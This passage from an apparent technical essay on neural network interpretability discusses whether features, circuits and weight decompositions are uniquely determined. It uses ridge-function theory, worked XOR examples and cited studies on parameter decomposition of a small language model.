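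In a deeper network, a sum of features is more likely to be only an approximation to the output. A unit in a later layer applies its activation to a sum of earlier responses, so the result is generally not a sum of functions of single projections. A sum of enough such functions, called ridge functions, can approximate any continuous function on a ball, but their directions may mean nothing. For example, the pentagon's summed output differs from 1.58‖h‖ by at most about 0.04 inside the unit disc. The function 1.58‖h‖ has no preferred direction, and every rotated pentagon approximates it equally well. A good fit to a sum of features is therefore weak evidence that the features exist. The cryptographic hardness result also applies to sufficiently deep networks.

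Some features may not be one-dimensional. Weekdays represented on a circle occupy a plane, and a function that finds the next day needs both coordinates. If several ReLU neurons compute that function, a query algorithm would list their directions as separate features. The experimenter might notice that the directions lie in one plane, but would need other grounds for treating them as one feature. Shi and colleagues report that replacing a model's activations within such planes changed its answers on two tasks, which shows that the model uses the planes. They add that a circle can also arise from correlated one-dimensional features in a compressed layer, so it is still disputed whether the circle itself is the feature.

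### Unique directions and many circuits

Liu sees identifiability as "a new reason for optimism" about interpretability, because superposition had seemed to make features impossible to determine. Research on circuits, which are parts of a network that are enough to reproduce some behaviour, appears to count against this optimism, because a behaviour often has more than one circuit-based explanation.

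Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to examine every candidate. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several subnetworks reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single subnetwork allowed several assignments of logic gates to its neurons. Méloux and colleagues also started from a proposed algorithm and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as the algorithm's variables would. More than one algorithm passed this test, and one algorithm could pass it in several places in the same network.

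Both results can hold for the same network. On inputs of 0 and 1, each of the following functions computes XOR:

A(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

A varies only along (1, 1), while B varies only along (1, −1). They differ away from the four binary inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), for instance, A is 1 and B is 0. Suppose a network outputs ½A + ½B and answers "true" when the output exceeds ¼. Queries to the real-valued output determine both of its directions. But removing either half leaves an output of ½ for the true cases and 0 for the false ones. Each half is therefore a perfect circuit on its own, so the circuit isn't unique even though the directions are.

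The two kinds of uniqueness concern different objects. Liu's theorem is about how one function splits into ridge functions, given its values on all real inputs. A circuit explanation selects components that are enough for a limited set of inputs, and sometimes assigns meanings to them. For example, if two neurons have the same weights and either is enough for the task, there are two possible circuits. But the two neurons count as one ridge function, so the theorem can't be used to tell which neuron matters.

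More access can sometimes settle the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a system that copies its input to two nodes and outputs the OR of the copies. Either node alone reproduces the output, so preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between them. Setting only one node to zero leaves the system's output unchanged but changes the output of a circuit made of that node alone. Testing each node this way rules out both single-node circuits and leaves only the circuit that contains both nodes.

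Different circuits can also produce the same behaviour in larger models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour and attributes this to superposition. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that some of them must produce nearly the same output, and a small difference in output does not change the model's decision when the margin is clear.

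Networks can also solve the same task in different ways. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 recurrent networks learned to track whether a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This is consistent with Liu's theorem, because networks that agree on every binary sequence may differ on other inputs.

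Liu is therefore right to be optimistic about one obstacle, the number of directions. The theorem does not address the harder problem of finding the units in which the network's behaviour becomes simple.

### Splitting the weights into finer components

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find such units in the weights themselves. It splits a network's weights into components that add up to the originals, and trains these components so that the network needs only a few of them on any input.

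In the pentagon example, the matrix W has two rows and five columns, and column j matters mainly when feature j is present, so the natural components are five matrices that each keep one column and set the rest to zero. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* reports that its method finds the corresponding components in Elhage and colleagues' toy model with a small error. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the same single-column matrices as the known answer when testing its method. Sparse data make this separation possible. If every feature were always present, the network would always need every column, and there would be no reason to prefer this split to another.

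The earlier method also recovered the expected components in two other toy models. One was the disputed model with 50 neurons and 100 ReLU functions, so success there is weaker evidence that the method can find computation in superposition.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extend the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix approximately as

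W = U₁V₁ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ

and allow more terms than the matrix has rows or columns. Each term, or subcomponent, measures the projection V·x and adds that multiple of U to the matrix's output. In the first matrix of a feed-forward layer, a single subcomponent can therefore contribute to many neurons, and a single neuron can receive contributions from many subcomponents. This makes it possible to describe both a concept spread over 100 neurons and a neuron that takes part in several concepts.

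The vectors V are reading directions, but the layer adds their contributions to each neuron and applies the activation to the total, rather than applying a separate response to each projection. The uniqueness theorem for ridge functions therefore does not apply to these vectors. A matrix alone has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so the choice among them depends on the extra conditions that the training imposes.

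The main condition is that removing the subcomponents the method marks as unimportant for an input should barely change the output. An adversary wholly or partly removes whichever combination of them damages the output most, and training penalises the damage. This discourages the method from splitting one mechanism into near-copies for different contexts. The subcomponents add up to the original weights, so keeping all of them gives the original output. If one copy alone also gives that output on some input, the others must have no effect there, which is impossible if they read the same direction and write the same result.

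The number of subcomponents in use supports this reasoning. Shi and colleagues report that the main decomposition starts with 38,912 subcomponents, and that even when it starts with half or four times that many, about 6,500 to 7,000 stay in use. In the transcoders used for comparison, the number of active units grew with the size of the dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues used the subcomponents to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, which suggests that some of them correspond to usable parts of its computation.

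The subcomponents may be incorrect even if their number is stable, and the removal condition holds only partly. Shi and colleagues note that after 320 steps of search, an adversary can still find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal drastically changes the output. Nobody knows the true components of this language model, so the subcomponents can't be checked against them directly, as they can in the toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues remark that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks.
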